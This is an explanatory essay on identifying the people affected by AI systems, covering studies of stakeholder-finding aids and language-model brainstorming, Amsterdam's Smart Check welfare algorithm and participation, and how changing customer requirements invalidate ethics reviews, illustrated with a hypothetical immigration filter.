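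A fair test would give some teams an aid and others the same amount of time without one. It would then record how many relevant stakeholders each team found, how many irrelevant ones the team added, and whether the team changed its design as a result.

Counting entries alone would favour any aid that produces long lists. A language model can name 200 stakeholders of the immigration filter in a minute, including people the filter barely affects. Listing former applicants also doesn't help them if the team does nothing about their data.

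Researchers would also need a standard for scoring the lists. They could combine the entries from all the teams, remove duplicates, and ask judges who don't know where each entry came from to mark the relevant ones. The judges should include immigrants and caseworkers as well as experts.

Suppose the judges accept 40 entries from the teams' combined list. A team without the aid lists 12 stakeholders, 11 of them relevant, so it has found 27.5% of the 40. A team with the aid lists 30, 20 of them relevant, so it has found 50% but must also read ten useless entries. The extra reading is worthwhile if the nine additional relevant stakeholders include Tigrinya speakers whose papers the filter garbles, but not if all nine are just more types of manager. Both percentages are too high, because the combined list leaves out anyone whom every team missed.

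### The Farsight experiment

*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled experiment that meets part of this standard. Farsight is a tool for people who build AI features by writing prompts, the instructions given to a language model. It shows them news about related AI incidents and uses a language model to suggest how people might use the feature, whom each use would affect, and how it could harm them. The suggestions appear in a branching diagram that users can edit and extend.

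The 42 participants worked at Google and had all written prompts before. The researchers randomly assigned 14 of them to each of three aids. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes alone listing the harms that an email summariser could cause, and to whom. They then had up to 25 minutes to do the same for a tool that detects toxic text, using their assigned aid. Finally, they spent up to ten minutes alone on an article summariser.

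| Aid | What it offered | Average change in harms listed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | Incidents, suggested uses and harms, and the full diagram | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | The same without the diagram, and with only one direct stakeholder per use | +3.00 |
| Envisioning Guide | A document combining Microsoft's questions about harm with a list of harm types | −0.14 |

The two increases were statistically significant. Practice might have caused them, since the last task resembled the first, but then the people with the guide should have improved too. Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide was tiring, because three of its users listed fewer harms afterwards. If so, part of the gap between the groups may be due to the guide tiring its users rather than the tool helping.

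The aids also changed how people searched. At first, most participants started from ways the feature could fail, such as producing a wrong summary. The same habit leads authors to overlook the effects of ordinary use. Afterwards, more participants started from who would use the feature and in what situation, such as students summarising articles for an assignment. All three aids had this effect, and it was strongest with the full version of Farsight.

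Full Farsight also did notably more than the other aids to make people consider indirect stakeholders. The researchers think this is because it had shown many participants indirect stakeholders they hadn't expected, so they deliberately looked for such people in the next task. Lite couldn't do this, because it named only direct stakeholders. This explanation seems plausible, but more of the Lite group had considered indirect stakeholders from the start, which left less room for improvement. With 14 people per group, a few individuals could also make a large difference to the results.

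Lite produced the largest increase in the number of harms identified and the smallest increase in attention to indirect stakeholders. A count of harms is therefore a poor measure of how many groups of people a team has considered, because three more ways to harm the same user raise the count as much as one harm to each of three new groups.

Several participants said they now thought more about users. One had begun by "protecting the AI company" and ended by considering end users. That is progress, but for the immigration filter, thinking about users would lead a developer to consider the caseworkers and not the applicants. Participants also disagreed about whether to count harm to people who don't use a product. When Farsight suggested that students without access to a maths tutoring app might feel left behind, some thought this was important, while others objected to including it.

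### What happened in the EASE workshops

Kaila and colleagues tried their nine "who" questions on 17 people from six teams that develop AI for music. The teams named an average of 16 stakeholders each, or 13 after merging duplicates. There was no comparison group, so the study doesn't show how many they would have named without the questions.

One team thought of users only when it reached the question about who would use the product. Its members admitted they had been detached from users and said they meant to change that. This is decent evidence that a prompt can help a team notice people it has missed, and it shows that a research team can overlook even its direct stakeholders.

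The workshops also split entries that were too general. "Artists" became musicians who test the system and musicians whose recordings are in the training data. Two teams added artists whose style is rare in the data, for whom the system might work badly.

The questions had drawbacks too. The one about inadvertent harm led some teams to consider physically impaired users, but many answers were about machines replacing people, which may have drawn attention away from other harms. Some participants found "Who is the data about?" confusing.

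Discussion among three or more people also produced longer and more varied lists. In small teams with a strong hierarchy, such as a supervisor with doctoral students, participants tended to converge on the same view. A junior developer who knows that the filter's training files name sponsors may still say nothing once the manager has declared the list complete. Kaila and colleagues recommend making sure that everyone can change the board and feels entitled to do so.

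The six teams were volunteers from 12 invited, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most. Several planned to involve users more, but it isn't known whether they did.

### A list written by a language model

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) had GPT-4 write the first list of stakeholders. They gave it an example about bank loans, then asked it to list the active and passive stakeholders of an AI system that screens job candidates and has replaced a company's HR manager. Active stakeholders build, run or otherwise shape the system, while passive ones are affected by it without contributing to it. GPT-4 listed six active and seven passive groups, including applicants' families, other companies in the industry, and unions.

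This looks like a good list until one compares it with the example. The researchers' own loan list already included applicants, their families and friends, the bank's employees, other banks, society, women and ethnic minorities. Six of the model's seven passive entries are versions of these, and only "labor unions / advocacy groups" is new. The list leaves out the HR manager who lost the job, although the question mentioned the replacement. It also leaves out past employees, whose records such a system might learn from. (GPT-4 is an old model by now, and a current one may well do better.)

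The researchers then cut the list to four entries to keep their survey manageable: applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, developers and the company. This removed families, which the model had included.

In the survey, which followed a one-hour lecture, 251 students from two European universities each read two short scenarios about a biased AI system in hiring or medical diagnosis. They picked up to two harms that a given stakeholder would suffer. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

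For patients, worse health was the most common answer, or tied for it, under all five kinds of bias, with 47% to 80% choosing it. For job applicants, the most common answer was usually lost opportunity. That was also the most common answer for the company, where it can mean missing good candidates rather than losing a job.

The kind of bias clearly affected the answers for only one of the eight combinations of stakeholder and field, groups of patients. Four others met only a more lenient statistical threshold. Each scenario had only about 16 answers, and some respondents chose "technology-facilitated violence" where the scenario contained none. Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that the students weren't speaking from experience in most of these roles. The researchers never scored the stakeholder list, so the study can't show whether a model finds people a team would miss.

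### Models compared with practitioners

A direct test would compare a model's stakeholder list with lists made by experts or affected people. The closest study from 2026, *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia), compares lists of risks instead. Its tool can start from five standard roles: developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. A language model takes each role in turn and names others who influence the system or are significantly affected by it. The tool merges near-duplicates and repeats the process until no new stakeholders appear or it reaches a set limit.

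The model then plays each stakeholder and lists risks. For a companion chatbot, the risk with the highest novelty score came from the model playing a parent, and was that a child would rely on the chatbot too much to develop real relationships. The risk with the lowest score was incompatibility with existing infrastructure, which the model listed when playing a product manager.

The researchers compared the output of their tool and two simpler methods with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in workshops. Only 108 of the practitioners' risks (44%) matched anything a model had produced.

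The comparison provides little evidence about what the practitioners missed. Zhou and colleagues evaluated only the matched risks, so ideas that no practitioner had raised did not count for or against a model, whether they were good or silly. Those unmatched ideas matter most to a team looking for people it has overlooked.

In a second experiment, 40 young chatbot users, most of them from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams. Six teams received a report of model-generated risks, and five received the same number of risks from the practitioners. All the teams then brainstormed possible consequences in three steps, from immediate to knock-on effects. Teams with the model's report listed 21.1 risks on average, compared with 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate risks, so the whole difference came from the later steps. The teams with the model's report also found more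 than twice as many socioeconomic and environmental risks (5.6 against 2.4).

This suggests that the starting material affects how widely people look. But no team started without any, and the researchers counted and sorted the risks without checking how many were irrelevant.

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) compared teams with and without AI help in ten workshops with 54 people. AI assistance improved the quality of assessments of a companion chatbot but did little for those of a system that allocates donor kidneys. They suggest that current AI may be of limited help with tasks that need deep expertise. The immigration filter is probably closer to the kidney system, since it also applies specialised rules to people waiting for a decision. A model may therefore help least with projects like these, even though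 missing someone there does the most damage.

### Which weaknesses have been tested

There may never be a complete list of stakeholders to score against. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says that naming every indirect stakeholder "can seem like an intractable problem", and that no formula determines which ones to prioritise. Judges may also disagree. In the Farsight study, seven raters scored 989 harms, with three raters per harm. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It may be easier to agree on whether someone is affected at all, but these studies didn't test that.

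There is partial evidence on whether far-fetched suggestions are a problem. Participants who used Farsight listed more harms, and the average likelihood and severity of those harms did not fall significantly. This is only slightly reassuring, because the raters agreed so little. For a maths tutor, Farsight sometimes suggested that scammers would use the tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. Some participants dismissed this as unrealistic, but another said that even a wrong suggestion helped them think about who else might use the tutor.

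Stereotyped entries are a more serious worry because a team may not recognise them. Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated stakeholders can become caricatures of marginalised people, and they have not yet compared their simulated stakeholders with workshops involving vulnerable people.

None of these experiments directly tested whether a finished-looking list makes a team stop searching. Wang and colleagues measured what people did on a new task after the aid was gone, but the harm would occur while the team was using the list. Govers and colleagues advise that AI should give only hints during early brainstorming, and only when people are stuck or out of ideas. To test whether a finished-looking list stops the search, researchers could give some teams the filter's stakeholder table with the annotators deleted, give others a blank page, and count how many teams in each group think of annotators.

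The Farsight study also did not measure whether designs changed. After seeing the tool's suggestions, some participants proposed appeals or human review, and one said they would reconsider whether to build the feature. Others felt anxious because the tool listed harms without offering remedies. These were reactions during a study session, and even findings that teams write down in workshops often lead to no further action.

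Until better evidence exists, the filter's team could have each member write a list alone, combine the lists, and work through a set of "who" questions. After that, it could ask a language model to take the role of each stakeholder and name other stakeholders. If the team records which step produced each entry and which entries later changed a requirement, it will learn which aids work on its own projects.

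## Must the affected people themselves take part?

Prompt questions and language models help a team guess whom a system will affect and how. The team could also ask those people. Most published guidance on responsible AI recommends asking them, but companies mostly ask their users. When Amsterdam consulted people on welfare about an algorithm that would screen welfare applications, the city took some of their advice but rejected their main point, that it should stop the project.

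### From desk work to shared decisions

Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation" ranks eight ways of involving citizens by how much power each gives them over the result. Researchers still use it to judge AI projects, but an ethical review can use just four levels. The findings in the last column are invented.

| Degree | What happens | What it might reveal about the immigration filter |
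|---|---|---|
| Desk analysis | The team works from documents, data and its own guesses | The filter recommends refusal more often for some nationalities |
| Consultation | The team asks people for their views, then decides alone | Many applicants photograph their papers because they have no scanner, and the filter reads photographs badly |
| Joint design | Affected people and developers work out features together | Applicants would accept a slower decision if they could correct misread dates first |
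| Shared decision-making | Affected people have a vote or a veto, including on whether to build the system | Applicants would accept software that speeds up approvals but not software that recommends refusals |

Consultation mainly adds facts that the team didn't have. Joint design also shows which compromises people would make once they understand the options. Sharing decisions with them may not uncover more facts, but it forces the agency to ask whether it should build the filter at all, a question it tends to treat as settled once it has signed a contract.

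Desk analysis can still find things that participants can't. A refused applicant knows what happened to her, but the team needs data to see that the filter refuses people from her country twice as often as others. The team also has to consider the interests of people it can't invite, such as those who will apply in ten years.

### What the guidance promises

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared what companies do with the reasons that guidance gives for involving stakeholders. They analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and civil society groups. They left out guidance written by companies so that commercial aims wouldn't affect the comparison. Then they surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them.

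The guidance lists five expected benefits. The table's last column gives the researchers' estimate of how much companies' current practice contributes to each.

| Promised benefit | Organisations (of 29) | Contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Giving affected communities more power over decisions | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting in which the system will operate | 26 | Medium, for a limited range of people |
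| Anticipating risks better | 22 | Medium, for a limited range of people |
| Increasing public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
| Letting the public scrutinise and monitor systems | 15 | Low, and limited in scope |

These are reasons for involving people, but the study didn't test whether involving them brings these benefits. It does show that companies are far from trying to involve them.

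### Whom companies involve, and why

Participants answered most survey questions about one particular system they had worked on. Typical end users had taken part in 58% of cases and domain experts in 23%. About 32% of participants said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved any such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public. Roughly two-thirds or more of the teams whose systems affected non-users therefore left them out.

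Kallina and colleagues also checked whether teams were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. They found no significant difference for users, non-users or the public. Only about 14 teams had involved affected non-users, so the test could have missed a modest difference, though probably not a strong one.

The most common purpose was to understand stakeholders' needs (58%). Many participants wanted to make the system easier to use (48%) or a better fit for customers' expectations (41%), but only 11% wanted to give affected people a say. Legal requirements were a reason for 28%, who ranked them second in importance among their reasons. The researchers conclude that legal pressure could be an effective way to widen participation.

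Companies also tend to involve outsiders late. The main methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which usually happen after someone has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective with its users or other affected people. Managers or the customer had set it in nearly every case.

Involving people earlier might produce unwelcome answers. Eight interviewees said that what stakeholders want could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with what managers or colleagues personally believed. One interviewee had found and reported significant risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about the possible "bad press".

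The participants were mostly men in the UK. The recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who already cared about it, and ordinary practice may well be worse. On this evidence, the company that builds the immigration filter would show caseworkers a prototype but never speak to an applicant.

### Knowledge the team lacks

Affected people know things about their own lives that a team can't easily look up. An applicant may know that her country's registry office spells the same surname three ways, which the filter could wrongly flag as fraud. People can also object to a use that nobody told them about, as the data worker in an earlier section did when he or she stopped labelling photographs of border crossings.

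A sceptic could reply that the team can get this knowledge more easily from people who see many cases, such as immigration lawyers. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tried a version of this. They studied a Dutch municipality that publishes a register of its algorithms, and chose Avola, a tool that applies written welfare rules to help caseworkers decide who is eligible.

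The eight participants were municipal staff, members of civil society organisations, and municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between residents and the city. After interviews and surveys to familiarise them with the register, they drew maps of the system and of who controls each part of it. The researchers used the maps in a System Theoretic Process Analysis, the safety method that works back from a loss. The analysis identified hazards that the register alone didn't reveal, including denial of benefits, a gradual decline in the system's performance, and people being unable to contest a wrong decision.

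The register is a low standard for comparison, though. A safety engineer might have listed the same hazards without consulting an ombudsman. No benefit applicants took part, so the study can't show what they would have added. De Troya and colleagues chose intermediaries because people often need technical or legal expertise to get redress, even though they can recognise without it that a system has wronged them. Unlike applicants, Dutch ombudsmen can also conduct investigations with which the municipality must cooperate.

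Lawyers and advisers would be a good first group to consult about the filter. But they mostly meet applicants who sought help, so they would know little about people who gave up after the first letter.

### A right to be heard

Even if a team could predict exactly what applicants would say, many people would still think the agency owed them a hearing, because the filter helps decide where their families can live. IEAI (2025), a brief from Munich's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, calls citizens' participation "a fundamental right" as well as a benefit.

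An applicant's right to put her case to the agency and appeal doesn't replace taking part in the review, because an appeal concerns a single decision and comes after it. She can argue that the filter misread her bank statement, but usually not that the agency should have kept software out of refusals. She also can't vote in the country's elections. These limits support consulting applicants more clearly than they support giving them a veto, which is a stronger right than being heard.

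European law leaves the matter fairly open. Under the AI Act, some deployers of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights. Rijo reports that this duty will begin on 2 December 2027. *Proposing PaFRIA*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues, notes that recital 96 of the Act suggests involving stakeholders in the assessment, but a recital explains a law and creates no duty by itself. ENNHRI (2025), the network of European national human rights institutions, goes further and asks for "meaningful stakeholder engagement" throughout the process.

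In the European Commission's May 2026 note for researchers, Mantelero placed a short section on the role of participation within the assessment method, right after risk analysis. He had stressed the importance of expert-based assessment at an expert meeting in Vienna in October 2024, according to DigiMed's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025). Expertise and participation are compatible if experts run the assessment and affected people supply part of the evidence, but participation is then a form of consultation, because the experts still decide what the evidence means.

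### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's caseworkers review welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit an applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm that would choose which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of applications with errors.

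Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a joint investigation of the project by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the plan, but the Participation Council did not. The council advised the city on welfare and had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates.

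City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, gives three objections:

- Treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud is discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to catch a few irregular applications is disproportionate. (The council's letter put fraud at around 3% of applications.)
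- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and other variables that could lead to discrimination, reduced the number of variables, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it continued the project, and the council stopped taking part.

In the first test, in May 2022, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The developers corrected this by changing how much weight each past case had in the training data. In spring and summer 2023, they ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications.

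Accounts of the pilot disagree. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a clear failure. Investigations mostly went up, and the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, the reverse of the first test.

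The journalists' version is more convincing because they published their method and data. It isn't conclusive, since the city ran the calculations for them and couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. *Researchworthiness*, the official Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, lists the system as out of use but still includes the advantages the city expected before the pilot, such as more equal treatment.

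In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city couldn't be sure that the model didn't discriminate. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often in its earlier tests.

The city abolished the Participation Council soon afterwards, in January 2024. According to the decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check. Until a new system was ready, the city planned to consult organisations that represent people on benefits.

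Participation clearly changed the model's inputs. It probably had less influence on the project's end, which followed from the pilot's results, although according to openresearch.amsterdam, the politicians' concerns reflected the council's. The council was right to worry about discrimination, but its members couldn't have known without measurement that the bias would switch direction between the tests.

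The council walked away before the first bias test, so the developers also lost its input on that test. Journalists later found that the pilot model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group that the city hadn't checked. One council member, Anke van der Vliet, had helped to found an organisation for women on welfare, so she might well have asked about mothers.

The council could also have helped the city choose a measure of fairness. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. By this measure, the first model was harder on foreigners, since it wrongly flagged 17.7% of them and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. Another measure is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. This was 39.6% for the Dutch and 33.3% for foreigners, so by that measure the model was harder on the Dutch. Lighthouse Reports calls the choice between such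 measures a question of values and context. Data scientists have no special authority on that question, and people who have been investigated know the harm a wrongful investigation does.

### Cost

In earlier research that Kallina and colleagues cite, AI practitioners named time and money as barriers to involving the public. For the filter, the agency would need interpreters and ought to pay participants for their time. Applicants may also fear that criticizing the filter will count against them, so somebody independent would have to run the sessions.

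Ignoring people can also be expensive. Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and it would have saved part of this by stopping when the council told it to. That is easy to say in hindsight, and a council could just as easily advise a city to drop a project that would have worked. Still, three meetings cost very little compared with a pilot. For a low-stakes system, a few conversations may be enough.

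### Unrepresentative participants

A council of fifteen people can't speak for the roughly 35,000 Amsterdam residents on welfare. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the whole council would never have backed Smart Check because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. People who volunteer for such councils often do have strong views or bad experiences.

How representative the participants need to be depends on what the team wants from them. If it wants to find problems, one person who notices that the model uses year of birth is enough, because the developers can check this themselves. Someone who has had a bad experience may be especially good at spotting such problems. But if the agency wants to claim that applicants accept the filter, it needs a representative sample of applicants, including people it has refused. The developers aren't representative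 either, so consulting only them would make the problem worse.

### Consultation that changes nothing

An organisation can consult people, change a detail and otherwise do what it had already planned, then cite the consultation as evidence of public support. The prototype tests in the company survey carry this risk because they happen late, when people can influence a screen layout but not the system's purpose.

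*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, found only 91 cases of abandonment among 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and controversies. In 77 of the 91, the organisation had already deployed the system. Feedback from stakeholders played a part in about half of the cases, but it was often a backlash on social media, criticism from advocacy groups or an investigation by journalists. The study groups such pressure with feedback that organisations asked for, so the figure doesn't show how often consulting affected people led an organisation to abandon a system.

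They also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects and five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Stakeholder feedback was a factor in eight of these 17 cases, technical and other development problems in 14, and ethical concerns in three. The sample is small, and stakeholder feedback can include a customer not wanting the product.

Better evidence is scarce because, as Chappidi and Singh explain, people are less likely to publish anything about a system that never materialised. If a group of applicants talked the agency out of building the filter, there would be no product, no incident and probably no news story. The lack of documented successes is therefore weak evidence that consultation fails. Amsterdam is unusual because it released its models and documents.

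Organisations can make their own consultations easier to judge. The Spanish consumer federation CECU (2025) recommends involving affected people from the outset and documenting how their participation influenced the outcome. Before the first meeting, the immigration agency could also publish a list of the decisions that are still open. Applicants could then check whether the list includes, for example, whether the software may recommend refusals, and decide if the meeting is worth their time. Afterwards, the agency could answer each objection in writing and name the official who accepted or rejected it.

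## What happens to the review when the customer changes the requirements?

Suppose the immigration agency has heard applicants' objections, answered each one in writing and approved the filter. Six months later, a manager emails the developers asking for another feature. They could build it in an afternoon, but it may make half of the review inaccurate.

Customers often work out what they want by seeing early versions of the system. Developers reorder their backlog to match, but nobody revisits the stakeholder table unless something prompts them to, so the review can end up describing an outdated design.

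### How a change undoes an earlier analysis

A new requirement can invalidate a stakeholder analysis by affecting new people, putting existing data to a new use, making a known harm more severe, or removing a safeguard.

When a change in requirements affects a whole new group of people, the group is easy to notice. If the agency extends the filter from family visas to student visas, universities obviously belong on the list. It is harder to notice when a change means that an existing group should be divided. A single entry for "applicants" may be enough while the software treats everyone alike, but applicants with missing papers need their own entry once the software treats them differently.

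When the customer wants to use data in a new way, the people affected may stay the same, but they gave the data for another purpose. Suppose the agency collected phone numbers to arrange interviews and now wants to search for applicants who share a number. Twenty people who gave the number of the same hostel could look like a fraud ring.

A change in requirements can make the same error more harmful. The reviewers may have been right to rate a misread date as a low risk if it only led to a phone call, but that rating is wrong once a misread date can lead to a refusal.

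Removing a safeguard often looks like an efficiency measure. Uber removed one when it switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking before the crash in Tempe. Agency managers could do something similar without changing the software. If they raise the quota from 20 files to 60 in an eight-hour day, caseworkers have eight minutes for each file instead of 24, and the developers may never hear about it.

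Losing a safeguard can also affect more of the review than is obvious from the new requirement. The reviewers might have rated five harms as low because "a caseworker reads every file". If that stops being true, all five ratings need to be reconsidered. Reviewers can make the affected ratings easier to find by noting next to each rating which safeguard it depends on.

### Three changes to the immigration filter

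Suppose the agency had first ordered a simpler system than the filter described so far. The software reads the documents and shows each application on one screen, next to the original papers. Caseworkers read every file in order of arrival. Over the next year, the agency asks for three additions. The table uses invented details to show what the team would have to add to its list each time.

| Request | People to add | Harms to add or rate again |
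|---|---|---|
| Original order: show each application on one screen | Caseworkers, managers, applicants, and the relatives and sponsors named in a file | A misread detail misleads a caseworker who doesn't check the original; a leak exposes private papers |
| Change 1: put complete applications first | Applicants who can't get a document, for example because a registry office has closed; applicants whose papers the software doesn't recognise; their families | Months of extra delay, in which a child may pass the age limit |
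| Change 2: score every application for fraud risk | Fraud investigators; former applicants whose files train the score; honest applicants whose files resemble fraudulent ones; employers and advisers whose names recur in suspect files | A false accusation, an investigation or a refusal; loss of control over old papers; loss of clients for an adviser |
| Change 3: send the scores to the police | Police officers; other members of an applicant's household; people with the same name as an applicant; applicants who are victims of or witnesses to a crime | Questioning or arrest; a suspicion that stays on file after the agency has cleared the person; fear of reporting a crime |

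The same mistake can do more harm after each change to the requirements. For example, the software might read a passport's expiry date as 2021 instead of 2031. In the original version, the caseworker sees the passport on the same screen and can ignore the error. After the first change, the software treats the passport as invalid and puts the application with the incomplete ones. After the second, the combination of an expired passport and a new job contract raises the fraud score. After the third, a police officer has that score. The software still misreads the same share of dates, so the developers' accuracy tests wouldn't show any change.

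The first change sounds harmless, and most applicants would probably welcome it. Suppose 1,000 applications are waiting, 200 of them incomplete, and caseworkers decide 100 a week. In order of arrival, both kinds wait about five weeks on average. If complete applications go first, they wait four weeks on average and the incomplete ones wait nine. The overall average is still five weeks:

(800 × 4 + 200 × 9) ÷ 1,000 = 5 weeks

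The agency has moved 800 weeks of waiting from one group to another without reducing the total. If 100 new complete applications arrived every week, caseworkers would never reach the incomplete ones. A limit on how long any application can wait would solve this, but the team is unlikely to think of one if it has listed both groups simply as "applicants".

The second change puts old data to a new use. The developers need past fraud cases to train the score, so they reopen former applicants' files. Some of the cases labeled as fraud may have been only a caseworker's suspicion.

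Even if the score were fairly accurate, most of the people it flagged would be honest. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent. The score flags 160 of these (80%) and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones (5%). The agency could truthfully say that the score is right about almost 95% of applications, yet about three-quarters of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Caseworkers still read every file, but they now see the score first. The earlier review assumed that they would read with an open mind, and somebody would have to check whether they still do.

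The third change may take the least work, since the developers only have to export a column of numbers, but it has all four effects. It adds people, such as an applicant's flatmates, and gives the scores a new purpose. It makes errors more harmful, because one could now lead to an arrest rather than just a refusal. It also bypasses the caseworker, because the police receive the score without the caseworker's reasons or final decision. If caseworkers clear all 490 honest applicants, the police copy will still list them as suspicious unless the agency also sends corrections. Developers usually estimate a request by how long it will take to build, which is a poor measure of its effect on people.

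Each request looks modest compared with the previous version, so a team that makes only that comparison may never ask hard questions. Reviewers would have asked them immediately if the agency had started by requesting software that reports suspicions about visa applicants to the police.

Changes can help people too. The agency might ask for the software to tell applicants which document is missing, so that fewer of them end up at the back of the queue. The reviewers would also need to recheck the list of stakeholders after that request, because some applicants would get the message in a language they read badly.

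### Choosing cards for every sprint

In each sprint, a team using ECCOLA, the card deck from Jyväskylä, chooses cards, records what it does because of them, and checks at the end whether it has done what it planned. It then revises its selection of cards and starts again.

*ECCOLA* recommends that everyone who will use the cards help sort them into piles before development begins. One pile is for early planning, and another is for the rest of development, which the team adjusts from sprint to sprint. If the team needs it, a third pile is for evaluating decisions or unexpected events near the end.

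This routine has advantages when requirements keep changing. The police request would probably lead the team to pick the card on privacy and data and ask whether the agency may share the scores. The notes from earlier sprints might also show that the team had accepted the fraud score on the understanding that it would stay inside the agency.

But the privacy card may not lead anyone to think of an applicant's flatmates. The stakeholder card is meant for that, and the team is free to skip it. Even a conscientious team will naturally assign the stakeholder card to early planning and may never return to it. In the blockchain project that tested an adapted deck, the team used an average of six cards per iteration, so choosing one card can mean leaving out another. A developer who exports a column of scores will think of data and security before thinking of new stakeholders.

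Early versions of ECCOLA were a fixed process for teams to repeat in full, but students found it too heavy and used individual cards as they saw fit, despite the instructions. The researchers then made free choice of cards part of the method. They acknowledge not knowing whether this is bad for ethics, or whether users make informed decisions about which cards to exclude.

A team could avoid most of the risk by making the stakeholder card compulsory in every sprint and leaving the other 20 optional. The discussion might take five minutes when nothing relevant has changed. This would bring back a little of the rigidity that students disliked, and a compulsory card can become a formality. But a team that opens its stakeholder list every two weeks at least has a chance to notice when it is out of date.

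### The 2019 workshop

ECCOLA's developers tried the deck with changing requirements. At a conference on software business in late 2019, eight researchers split into two groups. One designed an AI-based drone to help farmers improve their harvests, and the other an immigration filter. Both worked in timed iterations. At the end of each, a "customer" gave the group more requirements, and the group chose the cards that seemed most relevant to those requirements.

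Afterwards, the participants discussed their experiences within and between groups, and the organisers recorded and transcribed the discussion. According to *ECCOLA*, the developers then colour-coded the deck's themes and expanded some of the explanations and examples. Some cards had mentioned a past incident only by name, so a user might have had to look it up online.

These improvements show that the workshop tested whether people could understand and use the cards, not whether the groups missed anyone. To test that, the organisers would have needed their own list of people affected by each new requirement to compare with the groups' answers. The published accounts also omit which requirements the customer added and which cards the groups chose, so readers can't tell whether either group returned to stakeholder analysis after the first iteration.

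In *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics*, Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka cite a case in which surveillance drones were supposed to make landscaping work more productive, but productivity fell because the drones were loud and disrupted the people working on the ground. The drone project would have been a good test because a scorer could have checked whether the drone group considered farm workers, and whether it considered them again if the customer asked for more flights or a camera.

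The groups could raise awkward questions more easily than in a real project, because the customer was playing a part and couldn't cancel a contract. But they also had less time. In the tutorials that the developers based on such workshops, a sprint lasts 15 to 25 minutes, while the EASE workshop spends 90 minutes on stakeholders alone. A group that skips stakeholder analysis in a 20-minute sprint might well do it properly in a two-week one.

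In a similar workshop in 2020, three groups designed a system for monitoring the spread of COVID-19, and this time the organisers collected their written work. Three companies also adopted the deck that year. They told the researchers that it fitted their existing ways of working, but the researchers hadn't yet collected their cards or interviewed them formally. No test of ECCOLA up to that point had a control group.

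### Letting other people choose the cards

People outside the development team could also help decide which cards matter. In *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA*, Antikainen, Agbese and colleagues (2021) suggest giving each stakeholder 21 tokens to distribute among the 21 cards. The card with the most tokens gets the highest priority, and a card may get none. When an agreed trigger occurs, such as a new regulation, the stakeholders can redistribute their tokens, and the team adjusts its requirements and plans.

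The voting rule gives a minority more influence than a show of hands would. Suppose an agency manager, a caseworker, two developers and an immigration adviser have 105 tokens between them, an average of five per card. If the adviser puts all 21 of their tokens on the stakeholder card, it gets at least four times the average, even if nobody else gives it any.

This works only if the adviser attends, and the team has to invite the right people before it has analysed who they are. Everyone also votes on the importance of broad topics, so the vote can't show that the latest change affects flatmates. Antikainen and colleagues drew heavily on the first author's 24 years of professional experience. They describe their model as conceptual and hadn't tested it.

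Hundt and colleagues propose a stricter cycle. Before a project moves to the next phase, the team has to answer questions such as whether a technical solution is appropriate at all and whether the system is safe for the minority groups it affects. The team also logs its ethical decisions and has plans for pausing or winding down the project if someone finds a problem. This gives developers a legitimate way to call for a stop. But a customer's request usually arrives mid-phase as ordinary work, and it may not look like a problem to anyone.

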